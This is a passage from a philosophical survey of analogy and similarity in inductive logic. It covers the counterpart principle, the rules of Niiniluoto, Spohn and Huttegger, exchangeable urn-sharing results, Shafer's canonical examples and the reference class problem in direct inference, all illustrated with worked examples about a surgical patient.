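Hill and Paris (2013), in *The Counterpart Principle of Analogical Support by Structural Similarity*, considered a different kind of similarity, between statements that have the same form but concern different objects and properties. Suppose the first three windfall pears someone finds are all green. This suggests that the pears are fairly uniform, so it should not lower the probability that the next three will all have maggots.

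The counterpart principle generalises the example. Let θ be any sentence, and form θ′ by replacing every individual and every property in θ with a new one. Then

c(θ, θ′) ≥ c(θ)

where c(θ) is the probability of θ without evidence. The principle holds for any exchangeable function that one can extend consistently to larger and larger vocabularies while treating all the properties alike. Hill and Paris call this condition unary language invariance, and they defend it on the ground that nobody should assume the present vocabulary is the only one there could be.

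The proof treats statements like coin tosses. A large enough vocabulary contains an endless series of copies of the statement θ, each with its own individuals and properties. Each copy is either true or false, and the order of the copies doesn't affect their probabilities, so de Finetti's theorem applies. If p is the unknown chance that a copy is true, the probability that two copies are both true is the average of p². This is never less than the square of the average of p, so learning that one copy is true cannot make another less probable.

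The support can be slight. With λ = 2, Carnap's rule gives a probability of 0.25 that three pears all have maggots, and about 0.26 after three other pears turn out to be green. For every λ strictly between zero and infinity, the rule gives some increase for every sentence without "all" or "some", except those whose probability is the same on all functions that treat the Q-predicates alike.

Without language invariance, the principle can fail. Suppose there are only two properties, and it is certain that one is uniform (everything has it or everything lacks it) while the other is split evenly. Finding two individuals that differ in the second property proves that the first is uniform. The probability that one given individual has the first property and another lacks it then drops from 1/8 to 0. This probability function satisfies the analogy principle based on Hamming distance, so the two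 principles capture different ideas of analogy.

Later work extended the structural approach. Under a stronger version of the counterpart principle, a counterpart that replaces every symbol another counterpart does, and possibly more, gives the original sentence no more support than the other does. *Combining Analogical Support in Pure Inductive Logic* builds on this principle and likens its idea of analogy to structure-mapping theory, which AI researchers use to match relations in one domain with those in another. In *Analogy as Possible Identity within Pure Inductive Logic*, Paris and Vencovská (2017) studied a further principle based on interpreting an analogy as a possible identity. Pure inductive logic sets the meanings of predicates aside, so the conceptual spaces of Douven and colleagues belong to the opposite approach.

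Structural similarity doesn't help with orange and red, or with Mary, since even Carnap's c* satisfies the counterpart principle.

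## Rules in which similar cases keep their influence

In Skyrms's mixtures, the influence of similar colours fades as the counts grow. In the early 1980s several philosophers instead put the number of orange balls directly into the formula for the probability of red, so that orange could keep supporting red however many balls were drawn. They had to give up exchangeability, and some of their rules also violate Reichenbach's axiom.

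### Niiniluoto's rules and Spohn's objections

In 1981 the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto amended a system that he and Jaakko Hintikka had developed from Carnap's λ-continuum so that universal laws could have positive probabilities. He offered two versions. In the simpler one, an attribute that has already turned up keeps its old probability. The attributes nobody has seen yet divide the rest according to how much they resemble the ones observed:

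new probability of j = old probability of j × r(j, e) / r̄(e)

Here r(j, e) is the resemblance between attribute j and the attributes in the record e, and r̄(e) is the average resemblance of all the unseen attributes.

Suppose that any two of the four Q-predicates for blood pressure and outcome have a resemblance of 1/2 if they differ in one property and 1/3 if they differ in both, and that the old probabilities come from Carnap's rule with λ = 4. The only earlier patient had normal pressure and a successful operation. The probability that the next patient is of the same kind is 0.4. The remaining 0.6 is divided in proportion to resemblance among high pressure with success (0.225), normal pressure with failure (0.225) and high pressure with failure (0.15). Mary has high pressure, so her probability of success is 0.225/0.375, or 0.6.

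Spohn (1981), in *Analogy and Inductive Logic*, objected that the order of the cases now matters. Suppose the next two patients both have high pressure, and one is a success and the other a failure. The series of three has a probability of 0.0094 if the success comes first and 0.0063 if the failure does. Niiniluoto knew this and accepted it. Spohn replied that similarity gives no reason to favour one order if the names in the record belong to particular patients about whom nobody knows anything in advance. He would allow order to matter if "patient 3" just meant whoever came third.

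He also found that observing an attribute can make it less probable. With λ = 24 in the same example, observing the patient with normal pressure and success raises the probability of high pressure with success from 0.25 to 0.27. If a patient with high pressure and success is then observed, the probability of another falls to 0.269. The drop is tiny, but similarity gives no reason for it.

In Niiniluoto's other version, similarity also affects attributes that have already turned up, and predictions no longer converge to the observed frequencies. Spohn thought that the influence of similar cases should weaken as evidence grows and vanish in the limit. He designed a rule that works this way. Each of the k attributes gets a score,

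gᵢ = nᵢ + (λ/k) × [1 − Σ wⱼ h(dⱼᵢ, nⱼ)]

and its probability is its score divided by the total of all the scores. The sum runs over the other attributes j. The weight wⱼ is (nⱼ + μ/k)/(n + μ), which is Carnap's predictive probability for j with a parameter μ in place of λ. The function h rises from 0 towards 1 as the distance dⱼᵢ between the two attributes or the count nⱼ increases.

Without the sum, this is Carnap's rule, in which every attribute starts with λ/k imaginary observations. Spohn takes some of these away from an attribute that is unlike those observed. An attribute can lose at most λ/k, so real observations eventually outweigh the loss and Reichenbach's axiom holds.

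His own example has sixteen Q-predicates, each with an initial probability of 0.0625. After one observation, an identical case has a probability of 0.0957, a case that differs in one property 0.0620, and a case that differs in all four 0.0578. He admitted that the differences were small even though he had chosen the parameters to enlarge them.

Spohn's rule isn't exchangeable either. He gave up exchangeability because he couldn't satisfy it along with his other requirements, though he suspected that somebody could repair the rule. He was also uneasy about how much one has to choose, which for sixteen Q-predicates is 120 distances, two parameters and a function. It isn't clear whether a case's first or last departures from the target should matter most. He concluded that using similarity makes inductive logic depend on personal judgement again.

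Costantini (1983), in *Analogy by similarity*, and Kuipers (1984), in *Inductive Analogy in Carnapian Spirit*, continued the search for such rules. Kuipers argued that Carnap's programme already had the means to solve the problem. Huttegger finds the rules of this period interesting but somewhat ad hoc because, like Skyrms's mixtures, they have no known postulates.

### Sharing an observation between similar outcomes

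A simpler rule makes it easier to see what goes wrong with the order. Let K(i, j) be the share of an observation of i that counts towards j. The shares of each observation add up to 1. After observations x₁ to xₙ, the probability that the next outcome is j is

(αⱼ + K(x₁, j) + … + K(xₙ, j)) / (n + A)

where A is the sum of all the α's. If every observation counts only towards its own outcome, this is Carnap's rule.

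Suppose that every α is 1, that an orange ball counts 0.7 towards orange and 0.3 towards red, and that a red ball does the reverse. Green and blue share with each other in the same way. The table compares this sharing rule with Carnap's rule (λ = 4) and Spohn's rule after a run of only orange balls. For Spohn's rule, red is one step from orange, green is two and blue is three. Its parameters are λ = 4 and μ = 2, with h(d, m) = md/(1 + md).

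| Orange balls drawn | Next ball | Carnap | Sharing rule | Spohn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Red | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.066 |
| 4 | Blue | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.051 |
| 400 | Red | 0.002 | 0.300 | below 0.001 |
| 400 | Blue | 0.002 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

The sharing rule violates Reichenbach's axiom. If every ball in an endless sequence is orange, the frequency of red is 0, but the predicted probability of red approaches 0.3.

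The sharing rule only adds up shares, so a physician who shuffles the files gets the same prediction. But Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, explain that exchangeability also requires the next two outcomes to be as probable in one order as in the other at every stage. The sharing rule violates this second condition. After one orange ball, it gives "orange, then red" a probability of 0.34 × 1.6/6 = 0.0907 and "red, then orange" a probability of 0.26 × 2/6 = 0.0867.

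Changing the figures 0.7 and 0.3 to another unequal pair would not help, and a short proof shows why. The probability of i followed by j is

(αᵢ/A) × (αⱼ + K(i, j))/(1 + A)

and for j followed by i one swaps the letters. The two are equal only if

αᵢ K(i, j) = αⱼ K(j, i)

Now suppose that the first outcome was i, and compare "i, then j" with "j, then i" as the next two. Leaving out the denominators, which are the same, order-independence requires

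(αᵢ + K(i, i)) × (αⱼ + 2K(i, j)) = (αⱼ + K(i, j)) × (αᵢ + K(i, i) + K(j, i))

Both sides contain (αᵢ + K(i, i)) × (αⱼ + K(i, j)). Subtracting it leaves

αᵢ K(i, j) + K(i, i) K(i, j) = αⱼ K(j, i) + K(i, j) K(j, i)

By the condition from two draws, the first terms on each side are equal, so they cancel. If K(i, j) is positive, dividing by it gives

K(i, i) = K(j, i)

In a rule of this form, a similar outcome must count either as much as an identical one or not at all. For example, if an orange ball counts towards red at all, a red ball must count as much towards orange as an orange ball does.

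In the example, the only figures that work are 0.5 and 0.5. With these figures, red and orange both have probability 0.375 after four orange balls, even though no red ball has appeared. The proof doesn't apply to Skyrms's mixtures because they don't add fixed shares.

### How general the conflict is

Statisticians reached the same result while looking for a rule as convenient as Carnap's that could also handle continuous quantities. In *Kernel based Dirichlet sequences*, Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2021) studied the sharing rule for outcomes of any kind. They proved that the rule is exchangeable for series of every length if it meets the requirements on two and three draws. They also showed that the rule always meets these requirements if it sorts the outcomes into groups and shares each observation within its group in proportion to the initial probabilities.

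They left open whether any other exchangeable rules existed. Sariev and Savov (2023), in *Characterization of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya urn sequences*, proved that there are none when the number of colours is finite. They compare the colours in a group to shades of one colour. If an urn starts with one light red ball and three dark red ones, drawing either shade adds a quarter of a light red ball and three quarters of a dark red one. A person can learn from the draws how common red is compared with blue, but not how common light red is compared with dark red.

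Once the urn's initial composition is fixed, the only remaining choice is how to group the colours. In *Sufficientness postulates for measure-valued Pólya urn sequences* (2023), Sariev and Savov count five ways for three colours and fifteen for four. If every colour is its own group, the result is Carnap's rule, and if all the colours form one group, observations don't change the probabilities. They also extend Johnson's postulate by letting the probability of an outcome depend only on how many observations fell in its group and on the total number of observations. If there are at least three groups and every finite series has a positive probability, exchangeability then implies the same sharing rule.

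The groups can be awkward for a quantity like blood pressure. A physician might want a reading of 149 to count a lot towards 148, less towards 140 and hardly at all towards 120. But if each reading spreads its weight smoothly over a range of values, exchangeability requires those ranges to be fixed bands. With a band from 130 to 150, a reading of 149 counts as much towards 131 as towards 149, but not at all towards 151.

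Three changes that keep the general form of the rule fail to avoid the result. Sariev and Savov proved that if some observations add more to the urn than others, the rule is exchangeable only if it never learns from experience. They also proved that if the weight of the whole record relative to the initial probabilities can vary as the record grows, exchangeability fixes this weight at n/(n + θ) for some constant θ, as in Carnap's rule. Chorbadzhiyska, Sariev and Savov (2025), in *Some developments of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya sequences*, ruled out letting an orange ball remove some blue from the urn, although they allow for colours that leave the urn unchanged when drawn.

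A weaker requirement than exchangeability is that a series be conditionally identically distributed, which means that at every stage all future observations have the same probabilities given the past. The sharing rule with 0.7 and 0.3 fails this too. After one orange ball, the next ball is orange with probability 0.34, but the one after that is orange with probability 0.336. Before seeing the next ball, someone who uses the rule therefore expects to be slightly less confident of orange after it is drawn. Chorbadzhiyska and colleagues proved that when every observation adds the same total amount, a sharing rule that meets the weaker requirement is also exchangeable. When the amounts differ, there are exceptions, but only for special patterns of sharing.

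The weaker requirement does permit other rules in which order matters. In *A Predictive Approach to Bayesian Nonparametrics*, Berti, Dreassi and colleagues give one that discounts older observations by a constant factor q. If q is 0.8 and the initial probability of success is 0.5, a surgeon with two failures followed by two successes has a 0.56 probability of succeeding next time, compared with 0.44 if the successes came first. That suits a surgeon who is still learning, but the rule weights cases by their age, not their similarity.

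The sharing rule has another consequence, which is harder to defend. By a form of the law of large numbers, anyone who uses a predictive rule must be certain that the long-run frequency of an outcome will match the average probability they gave it along the way. Suppose red and orange settle at frequencies p and q. The predicted probability of red then settles at 0.7p + 0.3q, which equals p only if p and q are equal. So anyone who adopts the rule is certain, before drawing a single ball, that red and orange will turn out equally common. After 400 orange balls in a row, they still give red a probability of 0.3 and have to regard the run as an extraordinary accident. Chorbadzhiyska and colleagues note that most studies of sharing rules likewise find that, when the outcomes are sufficiently connected, the predictions converge to values one could have worked out at the start.

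### Huttegger's rule for several types of case

Huttegger's system uses records of one type of case to help predict outcomes in similar types. For example, patients with high blood pressure might be type 1 and patients with normal blood pressure type 2. A full recovery in either group is evidence only for full recovery, but it may count for less in the other group than in its own.

De Finetti had already studied such situations. A person with two similar coins may think that the order of each coin's tosses is irrelevant, but not that a toss of one coin is interchangeable with a toss of the other. This weaker condition is called partial exchangeability. The person can still learn about one coin from the other if the prior makes it likely that their biases are close. But the second coin's influence on predictions about the first fades, because a long series of tosses of the first coin eventually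 reveals its bias however the second coin lands.

Huttegger wanted a rule for lasting dependencies. He thinks the metals in Achinstein's example may have such a dependency, since their conducting electricity presumably has a common cause. Partial exchangeability is generally too strong an assumption for such a rule. Suppose the physician sees a type 1 patient, then a type 2 patient, then another type 1. Partial exchangeability says that swapping the two type 1 outcomes never changes the probability of the series. Under a rule for lasting dependencies, the swap can change that probability if one of the two outcomes is a partial recovery and the type 2 patient also recovers partially, because each partial recovery affects the prediction for a later patient of the other type.

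He therefore requires the swap to be harmless only when the outcome in the middle differs from both of the others. The order of two successive patients of the same type must also be irrelevant. His further assumptions are that:

- the probability of an outcome for a given type depends only on how often that outcome has occurred in each type and on the number of cases of each type;
- every finite series of types and outcomes has a positive probability;
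- the types of later cases carry no information about the next outcome.

The last assumption fails if, for example, the types are treatments and the physician changes treatment after a failure, because learning of the change would then reveal the outcome.

If there are at least three outcomes, and cases of the same type are not independent of each other, Huttegger's theorem gives the predictive rule. For a type 1 case, the probability of outcome i is

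(nᵢ₁ + βnᵢ₂ + αᵢ₁) / (N₁ + βN₂ + Σα₁)

Here nᵢ₁ and nᵢ₂ are the numbers of times outcome i has occurred in types 1 and 2, N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of cases of each type, and Σα₁ is the sum of the prior weights for type 1. The constant β cannot be negative. The rule for type 2 has the same form, with a constant γ that may differ from β.

Suppose that the outcomes are full recovery, partial recovery and death, that every α is 1 and that β is 0.5. The physician has no records of patients with high pressure, but 8 of 10 patients with normal pressure recovered fully. Mary's probability of a full recovery is

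(0 + 0.5 × 8 + 1) / (0 + 0.5 × 10 + 3) = 5/8 = 0.625

With β = 0, the ten records would have no influence and the probability would be 1/3. With β = 1, the physician would pool the two groups and the probability would be 9/13, or about 0.69.

The physician can find β by imagining a single case. If one full recovery with normal pressure would raise Mary's probability from 1/3 to 3/7, then (β + 1)/(β + 3) = 3/7, so β = 0.5. Huttegger thinks β should normally be at most 1, since nothing is more like a type than the type itself. A larger value makes sense if the types are sources of information and the second is more reliable.

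An urn model produces the same probabilities. Each type has its own urn, with balls labelled by outcome. After each draw from the type 2 urn, the ball goes back with another of the same label, and a ball of weight β with that label goes into the type 1 urn. Draws from the type 1 urn work the same way, except that the ball added to the type 2 urn has weight γ.

### When lasting influence is a mistake

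Huttegger's rule violates Reichenbach's axiom whenever β or γ is positive. Suppose the frequency of full recovery settles at 0.2 for high pressure and 0.8 for normal pressure, with equal numbers of patients. With β = 0.5, Mary's probability approaches

(0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.4

The result is even worse if the physician has ten times as many records for normal pressure. Mary's probability then approaches 0.7, even if there are thousands of patients like her and only a fifth of them recovered fully.

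The next table compares the rule with one in which the influence of similar cases fades. The fading rule starts with equal weights on the hypothesis that each outcome has the same chance in both groups and the hypothesis that the two groups' chances are unrelated. Every α is 1 in both rules, and every patient who didn't make a full recovery made a partial one.

| Full recoveries, high pressure | Full recoveries, normal pressure | Mary, β = 0.5 | Mary, fading influence |
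|---|---|---|---|
| no patients | 8 of 10 | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 200 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If the two groups have fixed chances of 0.2 and 0.8, the figure of 0.40 is an error. Say a person pays 40p for a bet that returns £1 if the next patient with high pressure recovers fully. They would lose 20p on average, however many records had come in. Spohn's view is right for such cases. Similarity is useful while there are few direct records, but after that it only makes the estimate worse.

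Huttegger answers that Reichenbach's axiom is the wrong standard when the types depend on each other. The frequencies may not show this dependence, and someone who knows about it should use that knowledge. His urn model is an example. A hospital might resemble it if techniques that work on one ward spread to the other, so each success on either ward makes later successes on both more likely.

But a physician who uses Huttegger's rule must be certain that the frequency for high pressure will match the average of the predictions for those patients. If the frequencies settle at p₁ and p₂ with equal numbers of patients in the two groups, the predictions approach (p₁ + 0.5p₂)/1.5, which equals p₁ only when p₁ = p₂. The rule therefore gives probability zero to a record that settles at 0.2 and 0.8. When the groups do converge, both this rule and the rule in which the influence fades agree with the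 frequencies in the long run. A constant β makes a permanent difference only if the record turns out in a way the physician had ruled out. A physician who sees a stable gap between the groups should give up that value of β instead of trusting the prediction of 0.4.

Huttegger is still right that Reichenbach's axiom can fail for good reasons. Suppose that on half of all days an infection in the operating theatre lowers every patient's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1, and that nobody can detect it directly. The long-run frequency of success is 0.5 in both groups. If the morning's only operation is on a patient with normal pressure and it succeeds, the theatre is probably clean, and the probability of success for Mary in the afternoon is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This remains true after a million operations, so the prediction should never settle at 0.5. But Huttegger's formula gives an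 operation from years ago the same weight as one from the same day, so the morning's success adds only β to a very large total and leaves Mary's probability at about 0.5.

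## Events of known probability as a standard of comparison

The rules described so far calculate Mary's probability by counting the outcomes of earlier cases, in full or in part. Other methods start from a known probability and use it either as a scale for measuring the evidence or as a frequency that applies directly to Mary.

### An urn as a measuring scale

Suppose Mary's physician has studied all the evidence and imagines drawing a ball from an urn of 100. If 50 of the balls are black, a successful operation seems more probable than drawing a black ball, and if 95 are black it seems less probable. Success still seems more probable with 75 black balls, but less probable with 88. At 82 the physician can't say that either event is more probable, and so gives Mary's operation a 0.82 probability of success.

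The physician can check the consequences of this judgement. If success is as probable as drawing one of the 82 black balls, failure must be as probable as drawing one of the 18 white ones. Suppose the physician separately matches full recovery with 60 balls and partial recovery with 30. Mary can't have both outcomes, so a recovery of either kind is as probable as drawing one of 90 balls. That conflicts with the figure of 82 for success, so the physician must revise at least one of the three judgements.

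A judgement that two things resemble each other has no such consequences. If two events are each as probable as a third, they are as probable as each other. Resemblance doesn't follow this rule, since orange is close to both red and yellow, which are less close to each other. Two coins may also look identical when only one is fair, and a fair coin landing heads is about as probable as the next baby being a girl, though the two events have little else in common. However closely Mary resembles the women in the registry, the physician must still judge whether her success is as probable as drawing a black ball when 90 are black, or only when 85 are.

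### Canonical examples

Shafer (1981), in *Constructive Probability*, denies that people have numerical probabilities in mind before they examine their evidence. If he is right, the urn doesn't reveal a number that the physician already had. On his view, people construct a probability by comparing their evidence with a scale of canonical examples, which are standard cases where the right degree of belief is agreed. To give Mary a probability of 0.82 is to judge that the evidence supports expecting success about as strongly as would the knowledge that a chance process produced success exactly 82 per cent of the time. The physician needn't believe that the operation is a matter of chance, or that the evidence is like such knowledge in any other respect.

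In a later talk, Shafer (2016) equated probability judgement with argument by analogy. His analogy is between two bodies of evidence, whereas Keynes compared the properties of eggs or patients.

Shafer and Tversky (1985), in *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment*, compare this kind of judgement to weighing something on a pan balance. How well it works depends partly on the questions people ask themselves. For example, most people can estimate how many eggs Americans produce each day better from the number of people and how many eggs they eat than from the number of chickens.

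Their main example is a 1,650-yard swimming race. After 1,000 yards, Curt Langley is about seven seconds ahead of a rival, Cowan, but is swimming much faster than he ever has. A spectator who has followed Langley's team for several seasons considers three possibilities.

| What Curt does | Probability | Probability that he then wins |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps up his pace | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Soon slows down | 0.15 | 0.50 |
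| Collapses near the end | 0.05 | 0.70 |

His probability of winning is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 0.87. A second analysis that also includes whether Cowan can speed up gives 0.88. The agreement is encouraging, though the same person supplied both sets of figures.

This is a good defence of the method. Nobody has a record of races just like this one, yet the spectator can use everything she knows about Curt, and anyone who disagrees can challenge a particular figure. Shafer and Tversky recommend thinking about how often such situations turn out in a certain way, or about what causes the outcome. They find bets less helpful, because wondering about the money and the opponent distracts them from the evidence. But if two physicians with the same records stop at 75 and 85 black balls, the comparison with the urn doesn't show which of them has interpreted the records correctly.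 Shafer accepts that the method isn't guaranteed to succeed.

### Different examples, different theories

When a ball is drawn from an urn of known composition, chance determines the truth about its colour. Using such examples as the standard of comparison leads to ordinary probabilities, an approach Shafer calls the Bayesian theory. Suppose instead that Keynes's physician knows only that between 70 and 90 of an urn's 100 balls are black and the rest are white. The chance of black is then at least 0.7 and the chance of white at least 0.1. These minimums are lower probabilities, and they needn't add up to 1. They suit the physician because Keynes left him with a probability somewhere between 70 and 90 per cent.

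Shafer's own theory uses examples in which chance determines whether a message is reliable. In one, a machine has a 0.95 chance of working properly, in which case it broadcasts only truths. When it isn't working, nobody can predict what it will broadcast. If it announces that a burglar lives in a certain rooming house, the degree of belief that he does is 0.95. The degree of belief that he doesn't is 0, because a broken machine's announcement would be no evidence either way. Shafer calls a set of such degrees a belief function.

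The choice of examples can make a large difference. Suppose police trace a burglar to a rooming house, and a detective compares the trace with the machine's announcement. Some of the roomers then produce perfect alibis. The next table gives probabilities that the burglar is one of the roomers without an alibi. For the lower probabilities, the detective instead assumes that there is at least a 0.95 chance that the burglar is a roomer, and that each roomer is equally likely to be the burglar.

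| Roomers | Roomers with alibis | Belief function | Lower probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

With five roomers, each has a chance of at least 0.19. Two alibis leave 0.57 for the other three roomers and 0.05 for outsiders, so the chance that it was one of those three is 0.57/0.62, or 0.92. Shafer prefers the constant 0.95 because the alibis have no bearing on how the police made the trace. That is reasonable for two alibis but hard to accept for nineteen. If the last roomer also had an alibi, everyone would conclude that the trace was wrong, and the degree of belief would fall from 0.95 to 0 in one step. Shafer doesn't claim that his theory is best for every problem. He thinks one theory can prove better than another only by giving more insight in many examples.

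### Receiving the frequency of a class

The spectator knew only Cowan's name, so in the second analysis she treated him as a random swimmer from the league. She thought about 20 per cent of the league's swimmers would have to slow down in the second half of such a race. This is direct inference, and the standard of comparison is now a population that includes the target.

Carnap's version follows from treating individuals alike. Suppose we know that the operation succeeds for exactly 800 of 1,000 women, one of whom is Mary, and nothing in the evidence distinguishes them. All 1,000 then have the same probability of success. These probabilities must add up to 800, so each is 0.8. If the frequency is uncertain, Carnap treats the inductive probability as an estimate of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For example, if the number of successes is equally likely to be 700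 or 900, Mary's probability is again 0.8.

A physician always knows something more about the patient. Under Carnap's function c*, adding that Mary has high blood pressure leaves her probability at 0.8, as long as the evidence doesn't include anyone else's blood pressure. If the evidence does include other people's blood pressure, Carnap's theorem no longer determines her probability.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled" in such cases (quoted in Williamson 2022, *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*). For a 21-year-old man with tuberculosis, this is the class of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. The rule is less clear for Mary, because someone has to decide whether five patients are enough for reliable statistics.

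The philosopher Henry Kyburg replaced this decision with a comparison of intervals. Thorn explains in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* that, on Kyburg's theory, a narrower class does not override a broader one if the broader class's interval lies wholly inside the narrower class's interval. The next table applies this rule to the records from the first section, using a standard method whose intervals contain the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time.

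| Class | Successes | Interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All past patients | 180 of 200 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Women over sixty | 32 of 40 | 0.64 to 0.91 |
| Women over sixty with high blood pressure | 3 of 5 | 0.15 to 0.95 |
| Mary alone | not yet known | 0 to 1 |

The five patients who match Mary most closely don't override the forty, because their interval contains the forty's, which runs from 0.64 to 0.91. The forty override the two hundred, whose interval extends above 0.91. Mary's probability is therefore between 0.64 and 0.91. The same comparison addresses the worry that Mary is unique. The narrowest class contains only her, but its interval runs from 0 to 1, so it doesn't override any other class.

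The result can change abruptly. If 34 of the 180 successes had been among the forty women instead of 32, the women's interval would have been 0.70 to 0.94. The interval for all patients would then lie inside it, and Mary's probability would jump to between 0.85 and 0.94. Weighting patients by similarity, so that each can count partially, would avoid this jump, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

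Thorn describes a case in which Kyburg's comparison gives the wrong answer. Of all the balls in urns made by a certain company, 51 per cent are red. One ball is in an urn of 100, and inspection shows that exactly 49 of the 100 are white, so at most 51 are red. Because the interval for this urn, 0 to 0.51, contains the frequency for all the urns, 0.51, Kyburg's theory still gives the ball a probability of 0.51 of being red. But 0.51 is the highest possible frequency in this urn, and the true one may well be lower. On Thorn's account, a narrower class overrides a broader one whenever people know more about its frequency than they would know about that of an arbitrary subgroup of the same size.

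Classes can also be rigged. For example, the class consisting of Mary and the eight women over sixty whose operations failed is narrower than the class of women over sixty, and its success rate is 0 or 1/9, depending on whether Mary's operation succeeds. Kyburg noticed this problem in 1961 and excluded such classes as unsuitable for projecting from one case to another, but he gave no general test for recognising them. Thorn's test excludes a frequency if the only way to work it out is to treat the target separately from the rest of the class. This matches the idea behind direct inference, that the target is like a random member of the class.

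### Two classes with an unknown overlap

Even a perfect test for rigged classes would not solve the problem of overlapping classes. Suppose the operation succeeds for 80 per cent of women over sixty and for 60 per cent of women with high blood pressure. Mary belongs to both classes. Neither class contains the other, and nobody has statistics for women in both.

The two frequencies alone do not limit the missing one. If each class has 1,000 members and 100 women belong to both, the operation may have succeeded for all 100 or for none of them, because each class contains at least 100 successes and 100 failures.

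*The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (Hájek, 2007) distinguishes two forms of the problem. The metaphysical problem is what Mary's probability is, given that it changes with the reference class. Hájek answers that probability is always relative to a condition. Mary's is 0.8 given that she is a woman over sixty and 0.6 given that she is a woman with high blood pressure, and she need not have a probability apart from such conditions. The epistemological problem, which is the one Mary raised, is which of these probabilities should guide her expectations and her decision. Hájek admits that his answer to the metaphysical problem leaves this one open.

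Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion until somebody collects statistics for women who belong to both classes. Thorn finds it reasonable to conclude that the probability lies between the two frequencies, here 0.6 and 0.8, as Kyburg and Choh Man Teng had held. Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* makes a more precise proposal. It considers pairs of women, the first over sixty and the second with high blood pressure, and keeps only the pairs in which both operations succeed or both fail. Mary paired with herself is such a pair, because she belongs to both classes and her operation has only one outcome.

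With 100 women in each class, there are 80 × 60 = 4,800 pairs with two successes and 20 × 40 = 800 with two failures. Successes therefore make up 4,800/5,600 of the pairs, or about 86 per cent. For frequencies r₁ and r₂ the formula is

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

Thorn argues that this set of pairs is more specific than either original class, so its frequency takes priority. The formula also has attractive properties. Frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.5, since the evidence for and against is symmetrical. If one frequency is 0.5, the result equals the other, and if both are above 0.5, the result is higher than either.

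The reinforcement is right if the two classes provide independent evidence and success would otherwise be as likely as failure. It can be badly wrong if success is common. If age and blood pressure are independent among patients whose operations succeed, and also among those whose operations fail, Bayes's theorem gives the missing frequency once we know the overall success rate.

| Success rate for all patients | Success rate for women in both classes |
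|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 |

If the operation succeeds for 90 per cent of all patients, then age and high blood pressure are both risk factors. A woman with both should expect a worse result than a woman with only one, so her probability of success is below both original frequencies. Thorn's figure stays at 0.86, because the class of all patients is broader than the two he starts from. That figure is too high, and so is Kyburg and Teng's interval. Both methods use only the two frequencies, but whether each is above or below the general rate matters just as much.

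The formula also gives both frequencies equal authority. Williamson criticises the same arithmetic in a different setting. Suppose a person knows that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and, on weak evidence, assigns a probability of 0.3 to a patient's cancer returning. If they learn that either both events will happen or neither will, the ordinary rules give each a probability of 0.5. Williamson thinks the well-established chance should count for more than the weakly supported figure. This objection has less force against Thorn's proposal, which is meant for two accurate and precise frequencies.

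### A conflict with conditional probability

Williamson also shows that Reichenbach's rule conflicts with the usual way of learning from evidence, even when one class lies inside the other. Suppose that 17 per cent of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, but that 97 per cent of those with tuberculosis do. Cheesewright is 21. If nobody knows whether he has tuberculosis, the rule gives him a probability of 0.17. If he has it, the probability is 0.97. If he doesn't, and there are no separate statistics for healthy 21-year-olds, it is 0.17 again. On a single set of conditional probabilities, the first figure must be the average of the other two, weighted by the probability s that he has tuberculosis:

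0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s)

This is true only if s is 0, so the rule gives inconsistent results whenever he might have the disease.

The obvious repair is to lower the third figure. If 10 per cent of 21-year-olds have tuberculosis, only about 8 per cent of the others can develop a cough, because the overall figure is 17 per cent. Williamson objects that direct inference then becomes too easy to undermine. A critic can always point out that Cheesewright lacks some property that makes coughs more common. Cheesewright's probability of developing a cough must then be below 0.17, even if nobody can identify the property. The reduction may be tiny, since everyone already knew that there are such properties. But its size depends on each person's prior probabilities, and Williamson wants a rule that requires a definite answer.

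He therefore gives up the assumption that all the figures are conditional probabilities derived from one prior. Each body of evidence has its own probability function, so the three figures for Cheesewright can't contradict one another. Known frequencies limit the probability to a range, and when there are two possible outcomes, one chooses the value in that range closest to 1/2. Williamson suggests that Kyburg and Teng's theory could supply the range. For Mary's records, the range is 0.64 to 0.91, so the probability is 0.64.

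The choice within the range can depend on how the physician lists the outcomes. If the physician had records of only the five closest patients, the range would be 0.15 to 0.95, and success would have a probability of 0.5. If the physician listed full recovery, partial recovery and death instead, each would have a probability of 1/3, and the probability of some recovery would be 2/3. Williamson accepts that probabilities may be relative to a person's list of alternatives.

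Someone who keeps all three of Cheesewright's figures can also lose money. Suppose he may have tuberculosis and will have a test tomorrow. Someone who uses the figures would sell a ticket today for 17p that pays £1 if he develops a cough. After the test, they would buy it back for 17p if he is healthy and for 97p if he is ill. They may lose 80p and cannot gain anything. Williamson defends his rules partly by arguing that they prevent avoidable losses, so he has a reason to lower the third figure, but he leaves open whether to do so.

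In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that the problem becomes easier when people make predictions about many individuals at once. For example, if two methods disagree about thousands of patients, a hospital can wait for the outcomes and see which method was closer for those patients. They concede that purely statistical tools cannot solve the problem for a single individual. Mary's case is of this kind, and she needs an answer before her operation.

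## Frequencies weighted by similarity

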